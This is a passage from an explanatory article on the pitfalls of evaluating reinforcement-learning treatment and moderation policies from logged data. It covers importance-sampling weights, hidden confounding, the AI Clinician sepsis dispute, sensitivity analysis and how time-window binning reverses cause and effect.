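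To test the estimators, the researchers split the patients at random 50 times, training on 80% and evaluating on the rest. A policy's true value must lie between −100 and 100, but the unweighted importance sampling and doubly robust estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. Estimates from a fitted model of the patients varied far less but were too optimistic. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30, while the model-based estimate for the learned policy was around 70. Even a value of 50 would mean that no patient died, and 70 would also require stays of about half the usual length.

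The weighted estimators gave believable numbers, but they used very few patients. Of the 3,855 patients in a test set, an average of 25 (0.6%) had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, but the formula above would give an ESS of at most 25. The matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree.

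Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched their decisions throughout the stay for only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps. No deterministic policy could match the doctors much more closely. On a forum, this would be like judging a policy for long, heated arguments on a few brief exchanges in which hardly anything happened.

### How never treating came out best

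One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other policy, including the doctors'. It gave weight only to patients who had received neither treatment at any step, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same reason for not using such estimates for sepsis at all. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so the estimate for a policy that would do so leaves out most of the deaths in the log.

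The same error can occur in the imaginary forum. Suppose the moderators warned every thread of a recognisably risky kind, 1,000 in all, and no others. For the policy "never warn", the 9,000 threads left alone each have a weight of 1, and the warned threads have a weight of 0. Of the 9,000, 8,550 stayed civil.

| Estimate of "never warn" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8,550 / 9,000 | 0.95 |
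| Plain importance sampling | 8,550 / 10,000 | 0.855 |
| True value | 8,950 / 10,000 | 0.895 |

The weighted estimate puts "never warn" above the moderators' own value of 0.935, although "never warn" is actually worse. The estimate treats the risky threads as if they would have gone as well as the others. The plain estimate is too low because it treats every risky thread as if it would have broken down. The log can't show how risky threads go without a warning, because the moderators left none of them alone.

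The ESS is 9,000 out of 10,000, so it doesn't reveal the problem, but the average weight does. That average should be about 1 if the propensities are right and the log covers everything the candidate would do. Here it is 0.9, because in a tenth of the threads the candidate would never make the logged decision.

The weighted doubly robust estimator made the learned sepsis policy look better than the doctors, with a fairly narrow spread over the 50 splits. But it relies on the fitted model, which overestimates the policy's value, so its own estimates are also too high. With the weighted estimator that doesn't use a model, the spread was wider and the policy no longer looked better than the doctors.

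### U-shaped plots

Some researchers used a simpler check instead of these estimators. For each patient, they took the difference between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the doctor gave, and plotted it against mortality. The plots are U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero, so patients seem to do best when the doctor's dose happens to match the policy's.

Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their learned policy and got the expected U shape. They got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

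The plot for the no-treatment policy shows only that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended is just the dose given. The other curves look similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Apart from a zero level, they divided the doses in the data into quarters, and most doses were small while a few were enormous. Every level except the highest was therefore close to zero on the scale of the plot, so a policy's curve was nearly the same as the no-treatment curve unless the policy recommended the top level.

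A forum could produce the same plot by comparing the number of warnings a policy recommends with the number moderators gave. Threads with many warnings are mostly in serious trouble, so almost any policy that recommends few warnings will seem to do best where moderators agreed with it. In the imaginary forum, 5% of threads broke down where the moderators' decision matched "never warn", and 20% where it didn't. Adopting that policy would cause 400 extra breakdowns, even though it looks excellent by this measure.

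More careful versions of this comparison are still in use. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a system that recommends ventilator settings. In two hospital groups, patients whose care was closer to the system's recommendations had 5.0 and 3.1 more days without a ventilator. The study weighted the patients to make them more comparable, which the U-shaped plots did not do. However, no patient's care was guided by the system, and weighting can only adjust for recorded differences. Nonalgorithmic also points out that the larger difference came from the smaller group, which had 283 patients compared with 1,011.

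### Diagnostics in recent studies

Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers always to examine the distribution of the weights. In a later paper, *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) also proposed identifying the records whose removal would change an estimate most and showing them to experts. On a forum with an effective sample size of 25, moderators could read all the influential threads in an afternoon and judge whether they resembled the threads that matter.

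Another check compares the weighted records with the whole population on features such as age or, on a forum, thread length. The sepsis study would have failed this check, because stays were 3.7 steps long in the weighted records and 13 in the whole population. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) report in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* that people who apply off-policy evaluation in AI seldom run such checks.

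The choice of evaluation method can determine which policy scores best. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data, in which random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the reward and the estimator.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (November 2026) report unusually full diagnostics in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model to propose treatments as doctors would, then used a second model to choose the most promising of eight proposals. On 500 held-out patients, a weighted doubly robust estimator put the policy's value at 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors (95% interval for the difference, 0.091 to 0.300).

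The ESS behind that result was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The interval is narrow because it comes from resampling the same 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. It doesn't account for errors in those models or uncertainty about the outcomes of treatment sequences that hardly any patients received. FQE also favoured the policy, but the doubly robust estimator uses the FQE model's predictions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

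Other rows in the study's results show how unreliable such estimates can be. The true values must lie between −1 and 1, yet the doubly robust estimator gave −1.498 for a random policy and 1.022 for a version of the researchers' own policy. FQE gave the random policy a value of +0.395, so the two estimates differed even in sign. A small network trained only to imitate the doctors had an ESS of 2.46 and a doubly robust value of −0.481, far below the doctors' own value. Small differences between its probabilities and the doctors' had compounded over each patient's stay. Pei and colleagues describe their figures as retrospective estimates, not as effects on mortality.

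At a second hospital, with 571 patients, they made the candidates easier to evaluate by blending each one with the doctors' estimated policy. They limited the candidate's share of the blend so that the ESS on validation data stayed at 10% or more and every patient's weight stayed moderate. The estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.058, with an interval that included zero. The patients and the available treatments also differed, so the blending doesn't explain the whole drop. With blending, the estimate applies to the blend and not to the original policy. The blended random policy got the same doubly robust value as the doctors, 0.330.

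The ESS can be too small to use even when sequences are short. Rhee's stroke study had 44,894 patients with only two decisions each, but its ESS was 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Doctors had chosen the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest, so some weights were very large. Rhee therefore relied on FQE, which estimated a small improvement over the doctors of 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the estimated improvement to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

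However, much of the reward reflected how ill the patients had been on arrival. Rhee used a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from their initial condition, then subtracted that prediction from the reward. The improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee treats this as a stress test because the subtraction can also remove some of a treatment's real effect, perhaps a quarter of it. A forum could run a similar test by predicting each thread's chance of civility from its opening comments and subtracting that from the thread's reward.

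Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes FQE, a check for enough relevant data, tests for confounding, a comparison with methods other than reinforcement learning, and a check that results hold across subgroups. Three highly cited clinical papers did not report even the first step. The checklist comes from a single registry and still needs testing elsewhere.

### Random decisions, short sequences and similar policies

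Despite these failures, old records are still worth using. Gottesman and colleagues compare ignoring them to telling doctors to learn only from their own patients. They advise evaluating policies that resemble current practice and use actions that doctors have often taken, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They also suggest policies that give some probability to several treatments, which keeps more of the data usable and leaves the final choice to a doctor.

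A candidate policy is easier to evaluate when it makes similar decisions to the logging policy because, as Sun and colleagues explain, the log already contains the outcomes of most of what the candidate would do. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) tested this on simulated data. Requiring a minimum effective sample size (ESS) was seldom necessary for candidates close to the logging policy. But when candidates were distant, too many false improvements passed a test based on statistical significance alone, and a minimum ESS helped screen them out.

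A forum can deliberately create good conditions for this estimate by randomizing borderline decisions. Suppose it has 10,000 threads and makes one decision in each. Moderators handle 8,000 clear cases as usual. The software warns a random half of the other 2,000, which are borderline, and records the 50% probability. The candidate policy would treat the clear cases the same way and warn every borderline thread. Clear cases have a weight of 1, warned borderline threads a weight of 2, and unwarned borderline threads a weight of 0. The effective sample size (ESS) is 10,000² / (8,000 + 4,000), or about 8,300.

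If 80% of the warned borderline threads stay civil and 60% of the unwarned ones do, warning increases the share that stay civil by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The candidate policy would warn 1,000 more threads than the forum does now, so it would increase the share of all threads that stay civil by about 2 percentage points. The propensities are exact, and nothing about a borderline thread could have influenced whether it received a warning.

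Content platforms use these estimates to choose which policies to test on live users. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the platform sets the probability of each decision in advance to make later estimates accurate without making the service much worse during data collection.

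## How unrecorded reasons for past interventions bias the estimate

When a forum warns borderline threads at random, the reason for each warning is known. In an ordinary log, moderators chose which threads to warn, often for reasons nobody wrote down, and the log may hold only the comments and the decision. A user may have reported the thread, or sent a private message saying that an argument was about to turn hostile. A moderator may have remembered that two of the participants fought the month before, or seen the same people planning a pile-on at another site.

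An unrecorded reason biases the estimate when it is a *confounder*, meaning it influenced both the logged decision and the outcome. For example, old feuds make both a warning and a breakdown more likely. The moderator on duty also affects the decision, but isn't a confounder if strict and lenient moderators see similar threads.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and can also make the patient harder to save. If the records omit the heart failure, an estimate based on them will attribute too much of the bad outcome to the delay. The paper also says that automated systems at technology companies act on features that nobody logs.

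### What the estimators assume

Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator all rest on the assumption that the log records every shared cause of decision and outcome. For a single decision, let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow action a, A the logged action and S the recorded state. The assumption is that

Y(a) is independent of A, given S, for every action a.

In other words, among threads that look the same in the log, the moderators' choices must be effectively random. For a sequence of decisions, this must hold at each one, given the whole recorded history up to that point. This assumption is called *sequential ignorability*. According to Namkoong and colleagues, researchers often rely on it without stating it, and it almost always fails when nobody knows how the logged decisions were made.

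### Why warnings look harmful

In the imaginary forum, 20% of the warned threads broke down, compared with 5% of those left alone (450 of 9,000), so warnings look harmful. In fact they cut the breakdown rate of the warned threads from 60% to 20%. The misleading gap of 15 percentage points combines two quantities:

20% − 5% = (20% − 60%) + (60% − 5%).

The first bracket is the effect of the warnings, a reduction of 40 points. The second is how much more dangerous the warned threads were to begin with, 55 points, which more than offsets that reduction.

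Importance sampling can remove the second bracket only if the recorded state shows which threads looked dangerous. Suppose instead that all 10,000 threads look alike in the log. The fitted propensity of a warning is then 10% for every thread. When we evaluate "never warn", each unwarned thread gets a weight of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, and each warned thread gets zero. The estimated breakdown rate is 450 × 1.11 / 10,000 = 5%.

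| Policy | Breakdown rate estimated from the log | True breakdown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 5% | 10.5% |
| The moderators' own | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Always warn | 20% | At most 6.5% |

A forum that trusted the estimate would stop warning people and expect 150 fewer breakdowns, but it would get 400 more. The figure of 400 keeps the earlier simplification that a warning never turns a calm thread nasty.

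The usual diagnostics show no problem. The effective sample size is 9,000 and the average weight is exactly 1, so the check that exposed the missing threads in the previous example does not detect this bias. A model of outcomes would predict a 5% breakdown rate for threads left alone, so fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator would also give 5%. Their agreement is weak evidence that 5% is correct, because they share the faulty assumption. A larger log would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

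Recording the reason for an intervention can correct the estimate. Suppose that users privately reported 1,250 threads and that moderators warned 1,000 of these, choosing more or less at random because they were short of time. Of the 250 reported threads that weren't warned, 150 broke down. Of the 8,750 unreported threads, 300 broke down. If the log includes the reports, a reported thread had a 20% chance of not being warned, so each of the 250 gets a weight of 5. The estimate for "never warn" becomes (150 × 5 + 300) / 10,000 = 10.5%, which is correct. The effective sample size drops to about 6,700, so by that measure the correct estimate looks less reliable than the wrong one, which ignores the reports.

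### Two forums with the same log

No analysis of the log alone can establish that a reason like this is missing, because a second forum whose moderators pick threads for no particular reason could produce the same log. Its 1,000 warned threads would have broken down at the ordinary rate of 5% if left alone, but clumsy warnings raise the rate to 20%. On this forum, never warning really would bring the rate down to 5%.

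Both logs contain 200 warned threads that broke down and 800 that didn't, and 450 unwarned threads that broke down and 8,550 that didn't, so any statistic computed from them has the same value in both. The forums differ only in what would have happened to the warned threads without a warning (600 breakdowns in one, 50 in the other), which neither log can contain. Evidence about this has to come from outside the logs, for instance from asking moderators what they look at before they act, or from randomising some of their decisions.

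### Rules without exceptions

Even a log that records every reason for removal may lack the data needed to answer a particular question. Suppose software scores each post from 0 to 1 and removes everything above 0.8. The score fully explains each removal, so there is no hidden confounder. But no post above 0.8 stayed up, so the log has no data on what happens when one does, a problem statisticians call a lack of *overlap*. The propensity of leaving such a post up is zero, so calculating its importance weight would require dividing by zero.

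Say the software removed 500 of 10,000 posts, and 190 of the 9,500 that stayed up caused trouble. A candidate policy would raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and leave up 200 more posts. If removed posts cause no trouble, the share of posts causing trouble under the candidate is between 190 / 10,000 (1.9%) and 390 / 10,000 (3.9%). Collecting ten times as many posts under the same rule would not narrow this range. A model could extend the trend from posts scoring below 0.8, but we couldn't use the log to check whether the trend continues above that score.

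A few exceptions to the rule would create some overlap but wouldn't necessarily make the estimate reliable. If moderators had restored 10 of the 200 posts, each would count for 20 in the estimate. The moderators presumably restored those 10 because they could see the posts were harmless, say because the offensive line came from a novel under discussion. None of the 10 causes trouble, so the estimate treats all 200 as harmless because it is confounded by the moderators' unrecorded reasons.

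Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that hospital records have the same gap for untreated severe sepsis. This gap produced the misleadingly good score for never treating patients, and it was also central to a public argument about the best-known system of this kind.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. The researchers trained it on 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital. They sorted patients into 750 states and used the same four-hour steps, dose combinations and reward (+100 for survival, −100 for death) as the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues. They built 500 versions,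 kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. Weighted importance sampling estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations also had the lowest mortality.

The size of that gap is a reason for doubt. Preventing one death per 100 patients adds at most two points to the value. Unless patients also left intensive care sooner, a gap of 27.6 points would require nearly 14 fewer deaths per 100, in a group where about 16 per 100 died in hospital. Testing in other hospitals guards against a version that looked good in Boston by luck, but it doesn't remove confounding, because doctors everywhere treat sicker patients differently.

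In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They blamed the evaluation, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but importance sampling gives it little weight when scoring a policy that would have treated the patient differently. They also argued that differences in how sick patients were had confounded the mortality comparison, as in the U-shaped plots.

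Some of their arguments were weaker. They tried to reproduce the system using their own code, one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and they illustrated its failings with a single patient whose low blood pressure it left untreated for hours. They also suggested that importance sampling had taught the system to avoid treating the very sick, but the original study used it only to evaluate finished policies and choose among them.

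Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the estimate for the no-drug policy counts only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explained their own result. They argued that a bias towards healthy, untreated patients should have led their policy to recommend no drugs, but it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They had also excluded rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the decisions in the training data matched the recommended treatment.

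That answers a criticism of what the policy recommends. It is harder to establish which patients the estimate relies on, and the patients whose treatment matches the policy can be unusual even if the policy doesn't resemble "no drugs". The original study softened the policy for evaluation, letting it choose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time, so that every patient had some weight. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, one disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would at the same propensity. The reply didn't report the effective sample size or describe the most heavily weighted patients, which together would have largely settled the question.

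Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of how patients change over time by simulating the doctors' own treatment decisions. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This is a fair check on the arithmetic, but a badly confounded model would pass it too. In the imaginary forum, a model that attributes breakdowns to warnings correctly predicts a rate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5% under the moderators' policy, and its predictions go wrong only when the policy changes.

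The two sides were closer on clinical use than their tone suggests. The reply described the system as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for prospective trials.

### What has happened since

Progress towards such a trial has been slow. The first study ran the system in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty did not see its recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The registry record, which Syfrah (2022) reproduces, gives a target of 15 participants and a planned finish in August 2024. The study's measures include how far other doctors agreed with the suggested doses, but the study has no comparison that could show whether the advice saves lives. The next study would use the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* lists it as not yet enrolling and describes it as a feasibility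 test before a large randomised trial. Neither entry lists any results.

In a simulated intensive care unit, doctors rejected most of the unsafe AI recommendations they received. However, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) acknowledges that "unsafe" meant a dose most clinicians would consider wrong. Such a test can catch gross errors, but it can't identify a policy that is better than current practice.

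In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis model on patient records and on written cases. On the records of 6,928 patients, weighted importance sampling favoured the model over the doctors by 2.97 points (95% interval, 1.22 to 4.61). In the cases where reasonable treatments varied most, the estimate fell to −1.43, with an interval that included zero. They then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, for which a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment. Always following the model's top recommendation would have produced an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice.

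Doctors who saw that recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time. Their improvement over unaided doctors was not statistically significant, but they clearly did better than the advice itself, often by choosing a treatment close to a poor recommendation. So the value of a policy when followed exactly may be a poor guide to what happens when people can adapt its advice. The experiment measured expert opinion of the choices and did not follow any patients.

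A large randomised trial offers less direct evidence about the AI Clinician, which on average recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (ARISE FLUIDS Investigators, 2026) compared restricted fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. The trial enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. Restricting fluid and starting vasopressors early did not increase the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital. These were emergency patients on a fixed plan, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each person. But it makes it hard to believe that a general shift towards less fluid and more vasopressor would prevent most deaths.

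### How strong would a hidden reason have to be?

Without a trial, evaluators can still ask how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn their conclusion. This is *sensitivity analysis*. Namkoong and colleagues extend a standard version, due to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, from single decisions to sequences. Take two threads with the same recorded history h but different hidden circumstances, u and u′. For any two actions a and a′, the analysis assumes that

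[π_β(a | h, u) / π_β(a′ | h, u)] ÷ [π_β(a | h, u′) / π_β(a′ | h, u′)] ≤ Γ.

With only two actions, this means hidden circumstances can multiply the odds of a warning by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a private report could raise the odds of a warning from 1:9 to at most 2:9.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the limit carries over to the missing figure. The odds that a warned thread would have broken down on its own are at most Γ times the odds for similar-looking threads that got no warning. In the forum, unwarned threads broke down 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. The worst case for "never warn" is then:

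| Γ | Highest possible breakdown rate of the warned threads without a warning | Highest possible rate for "never warn" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 4.75 | 20% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 7.9% |
| 28.5 | 60% | 10.5% |

The false conclusion that "never warn" beats the moderators holds until Γ reaches 4.75. The true situation requires a Γ of 28.5, because the moderators warned 57% of the threads that would otherwise have broken down and only 4.5% of the rest. An evaluator might still mistake the conclusion for a robust one, since a hidden reason that multiplies the odds of a warning almost fivefold sounds extreme. Good judgment based on unrecorded information makes Γ large. A plausible value can't be estimated from the log, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions.

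### Why sequences are worse

When a hidden reason affects every decision in a sequence, its influence multiplies across decisions, as the importance weights do. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect. In forum terms, half the threads are good-natured and stay civil whatever moderators do, while the other half always break down. Moderators can tell which are which, but the log doesn't show it. At each decision, they stay out of a good-natured thread 58.6% of the time and out of a bad one 41.4% of the time, which corresponds to a Γ of only 2.

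Among threads where moderators stayed out every time, good-natured ones outnumber bad ones by Γ^(T/2) to 1 after T decisions. Importance sampling would therefore estimate that always staying out keeps 59% of threads civil when there is one decision, 85% when there are five and 97% when there are ten, although the true figure is always 50%. A bound that allows for this bias has to widen just as fast, so it soon becomes almost uninformative as threads get longer.

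Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden reasons affect only one decision, at a known point. A simple bound would multiply or divide every weighted outcome by Γ, whichever is worse for the candidate policy. Their method is less pessimistic because it requires the hidden factor to be consistent with the recorded data. It fits a model to the weighted outcomes and penalises errors Γ times as heavily when the outcome is worse than predicted. This makes the predictions lower and therefore more cautious.

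The method was tested in simulations where the true answer was known. One simulation compared sepsis policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, with hidden illnesses influencing that first decision. Giving antibiotics was better. With the hidden influence set at a Γ of 5, the method supported that conclusion up to a Γ of 5.6, while the simple bound supported it only up to 1.75.

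The other simulation concerned children with autism who spoke very little. One plan started with language therapy and added a speech device after 12 weeks for children who were slow to respond. The alternative used the device throughout. When the researchers made the first plan worse, ordinary off-policy evaluation still gave it a higher estimate, and the sensitivity analysis showed that a Γ of 2 could explain its entire apparent advantage. When they made the first plan better, the conclusion that it was better held for Γ up to 4.2.

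These results depend on how the researchers set up the simulations. They knew which decision was confounded, kept the sequences short and made sure the logged decisions varied enough to provide overlap. Even so, overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps. The researchers leave open how to handle two to five confounded decisions, which a forum would face if moderators drew on private reports each time they returned to a thread.

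The method would suit a forum where a moderator makes the first decision using private information and software makes all later decisions from the recorded text. But if the software always responds to the same text in the same way, the log again has no other responses to that text.

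## How time windows put effects before causes

Even if a log records every reason for a decision, researchers can lose that information when they prepare the data for training. Comments, reports and warnings arrive at irregular times, but a standard Markov decision process has one state and one decision per step. Researchers usually handle this by binning, which means dividing the log into equal time windows and summarising each one.

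Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give the usual definition. If a record starts at time t₀ and each window lasts Δt, the boundaries are

tₖ = t₀ + kΔt,

and window k runs from tₖ up to, but not including, tₖ₊₁. In their hospital data, the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a window together form one action. Most sepsis studies use four-hour windows, which the AI Clinician popularised.

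The researchers must then choose which window's state to pair with each window's action. If events follow one another quickly, both obvious pairings get the order of events wrong.

### An insult, a warning and an apology

A forum log might be cut into ten-minute windows. A thread is calm from 12:00 to 12:10. At 12:12 somebody posts an insult, at 12:15 a moderator warns them, and at 12:18 they apologise. The discussion is calm again from 12:20.

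| How the data are arranged | State | Decision | What seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original times | Insult | Warning | Apology |
| State from the same window | Insult and apology | Warning | Calm discussion |
| State from the window before | Calm discussion | Warning | Insult and apology |

In the same-window arrangement, the state already contains the warning's effect. This is leakage, as with the locked flag, but no single field causes it. The apology is a legitimate input for any decision made after 12:18.

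Suppose that 1,000 windows each contain one insult and that moderators, choosing at random, warn in 600 of them. An apology follows in 360 of the warned windows (60%) and 20 of the other 400 (5%). The rule "warn if there is an apology" matches the moderators' decisions in the 360 windows with both a warning and an apology and the 380 with neither, or 74% of the total. Warning after every insult matches them in only 60%. A test on the log would favour the first rule, but on the live forum that rule would never warn, because nobody has apologised yet when the decision is due.

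Estimates of a policy's value go wrong too. Suppose 90% of threads with an apology stay civil, compared with 40% of those without, whether or not a moderator stepped in. Warnings help by raising the share of threads with an apology from 5% to 60%, which raises the share that stay civil from 42.5% (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 40%) to 70% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%). But an evaluator who compares warned and unwarned windows with the same state will find no difference, because the state already includes the apology. The evaluator will estimate that both "always warn" and "never warn" keep 59% of threads civil, which is the moderators' own value. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease, describes this kind of leakage as a bias towards the logging policy and notes that detailed patient states often contain it.

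### Taking the state from the window before

The usual remedy is to pair the state at the end of window k with the action in window k + 1, so that no observation in the state can be later than the treatment. Sun and Tang do this, as do Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026). *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, the paper by Frost and colleagues, cites *Off by a Beat*, a 2026 paper on sepsis treatment by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, for the danger of taking the state and action from the same window.

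Shifting the action by one window removes the apology from the state but also removes the insult, so the moderator seems to have warned a calm thread and caused the insult. Suppose an insult occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 windows that each follow a calm one, and moderators respond to 600 of them with a warning in the same window. In the binned log, an insult appears to follow all 600 warnings but only 400 (4.3%) of the 9,400 decisions not to warn. A model trained to copy the moderators then can't predict which calm threads to warn, and one rewarded for preventing insults learns that warnings provoke them.

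How often this happens depends on how quickly people react. If a response comes d minutes after its trigger, windows last w minutes, and the boundaries fall at random, the chance that both land in the same window is

1 − d / w, when d is less than w.

In a log with ten-minute windows, a moderator who responds to an insult in three minutes has a 70% chance of appearing to act before it. The chance rises to 90% if the moderator responds in one minute, so faster moderation makes the log more misleading.

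Frost and colleagues measured the problem in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving insulin, which lowers blood glucose. They found about 41,000 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin or a low reading by a decrease. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single window and therefore appeared in reverse order. The share was already high with one-hour windows and rose as the windows widened. Some of the readings may not have prompted the change that followed, but most probably did, given the short delays.

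Binning also merged separate insulin adjustments into one and hid dangerous readings by averaging them with others. A reading of 3 mmol/L, which is too low, and one of 9 average to 6, which is normal. On a forum, averaging hostility across comments could hide one threat among nineteen friendly replies.

### How averaging can reverse an estimated effect

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, treat this loss of detail as a form of confounding. If a moderator issued a warning because of one threat, but the training data contain only the average hostility, the reason for the warning is missing, just as if the log had never recorded the threat.

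One demonstration used a simulated spring that an action could push. The action was more likely when recent measurements were low, and about four in five measurements were missing, to imitate irregular records. Models were fitted to the original data and to averages over windows 10, 20 and 25 steps wide. With the two widest windows, the models reversed the direction of the action's effect. A model that used the original measurement times recovered the true effect. When the action didn't depend on past measurements, every model got the effect right, so the error required both wide windows and actions that depended on past measurements.

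### A simulated trial of insulin policies

To test how binning affects a finished policy, Frost and colleagues used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. A trained policy stood in for a competent clinician, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and generated a log of 10 million steps.

The researchers made several versions of this log. One kept the original decision times, one used two-hour windows, one used four-hour windows, and another recorded a new decision every ten minutes, so that an hour at one insulin rate became six identical choices. On each version they trained policies by behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, with 50 training runs for each combination. They then ran the policies on six virtual patients who were not in the training data and compared the results with forecasts from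 fitted Q-evaluation.

| Version of the log | Best result in the simulator | Forecast from fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Clearly better than the logging policy | Reasonably accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | Slightly better than the logging policy | Reasonably accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No better than the logging policy | 1.5 to 3 times too high |
| Four-hour windows | Worse than the logging policy | 1.5 to 3 times too high |

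Policies trained on four-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original times. Reversed order can't account for all of that, because policies trained on the ten-minute version, which keeps events in order, also fell well short of those trained on the original times. Frost and colleagues suggest that the ten-minute policies had learned to expect another chance to adjust the dose in ten minutes. If the next chance came two hours later, a dose meant for ten minutes could do harm. The further loss from binning into four-hour windows combines the effects of reversed order, averaging and merged decisions, which the experiment doesn't separate.

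The trial may also overstate the harm from wide windows. It tested the policies with a decision every ten minutes or after gaps of up to two hours, so those trained on four-hour windows never ran on the schedule they had learned. Such a policy might do less harm in a hospital that consulted it every four hours, although its training data would still have events in the wrong order.

Another limit is that the simulator's random gaps had nothing to do with the patient's condition. In practice, clinicians return sooner to a patient who worries them, and moderators look more often at a heated thread. The simulated state was also simple, with only glucose, insulin rate, time of day and recent carbohydrates. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), the preprint of the study, suggests that richer hospital records might withstand binning better. But irregular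 timing in real records carries information that binning discards, so the loss could also be larger. The study covers only methods that learn without modelling how patients change, and it doesn't test importance sampling.

### Why evaluation on binned data misses the error

The misleading forecasts came from data binned the same way as the training data. In the forum example, the binned log shows no insult after 9,000 of the 9,400 decisions to stay out. Fitted Q-evaluation would therefore predict that a policy of never warning leaves 95.7% of windows free of insults, compared with 90% under the moderators. The true figure would be at most 90%, because every insult came before its warning and would have happened anyway.

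Holding out part of the log doesn't help, because the held-out windows contain the same reversed pairs. Importance sampling also gives 95.7%, with an effective sample size of 9,400 out of 10,000. Frost and colleagues computed their forecasts for the starting conditions of the six new patients and still got inflated figures.

A prospective test would expose the error, but such tests are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a trial with patients. In 43 of the 50, the researchers resampled the data into regular intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and only one modelled the irregular timing.

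### Shorter windows

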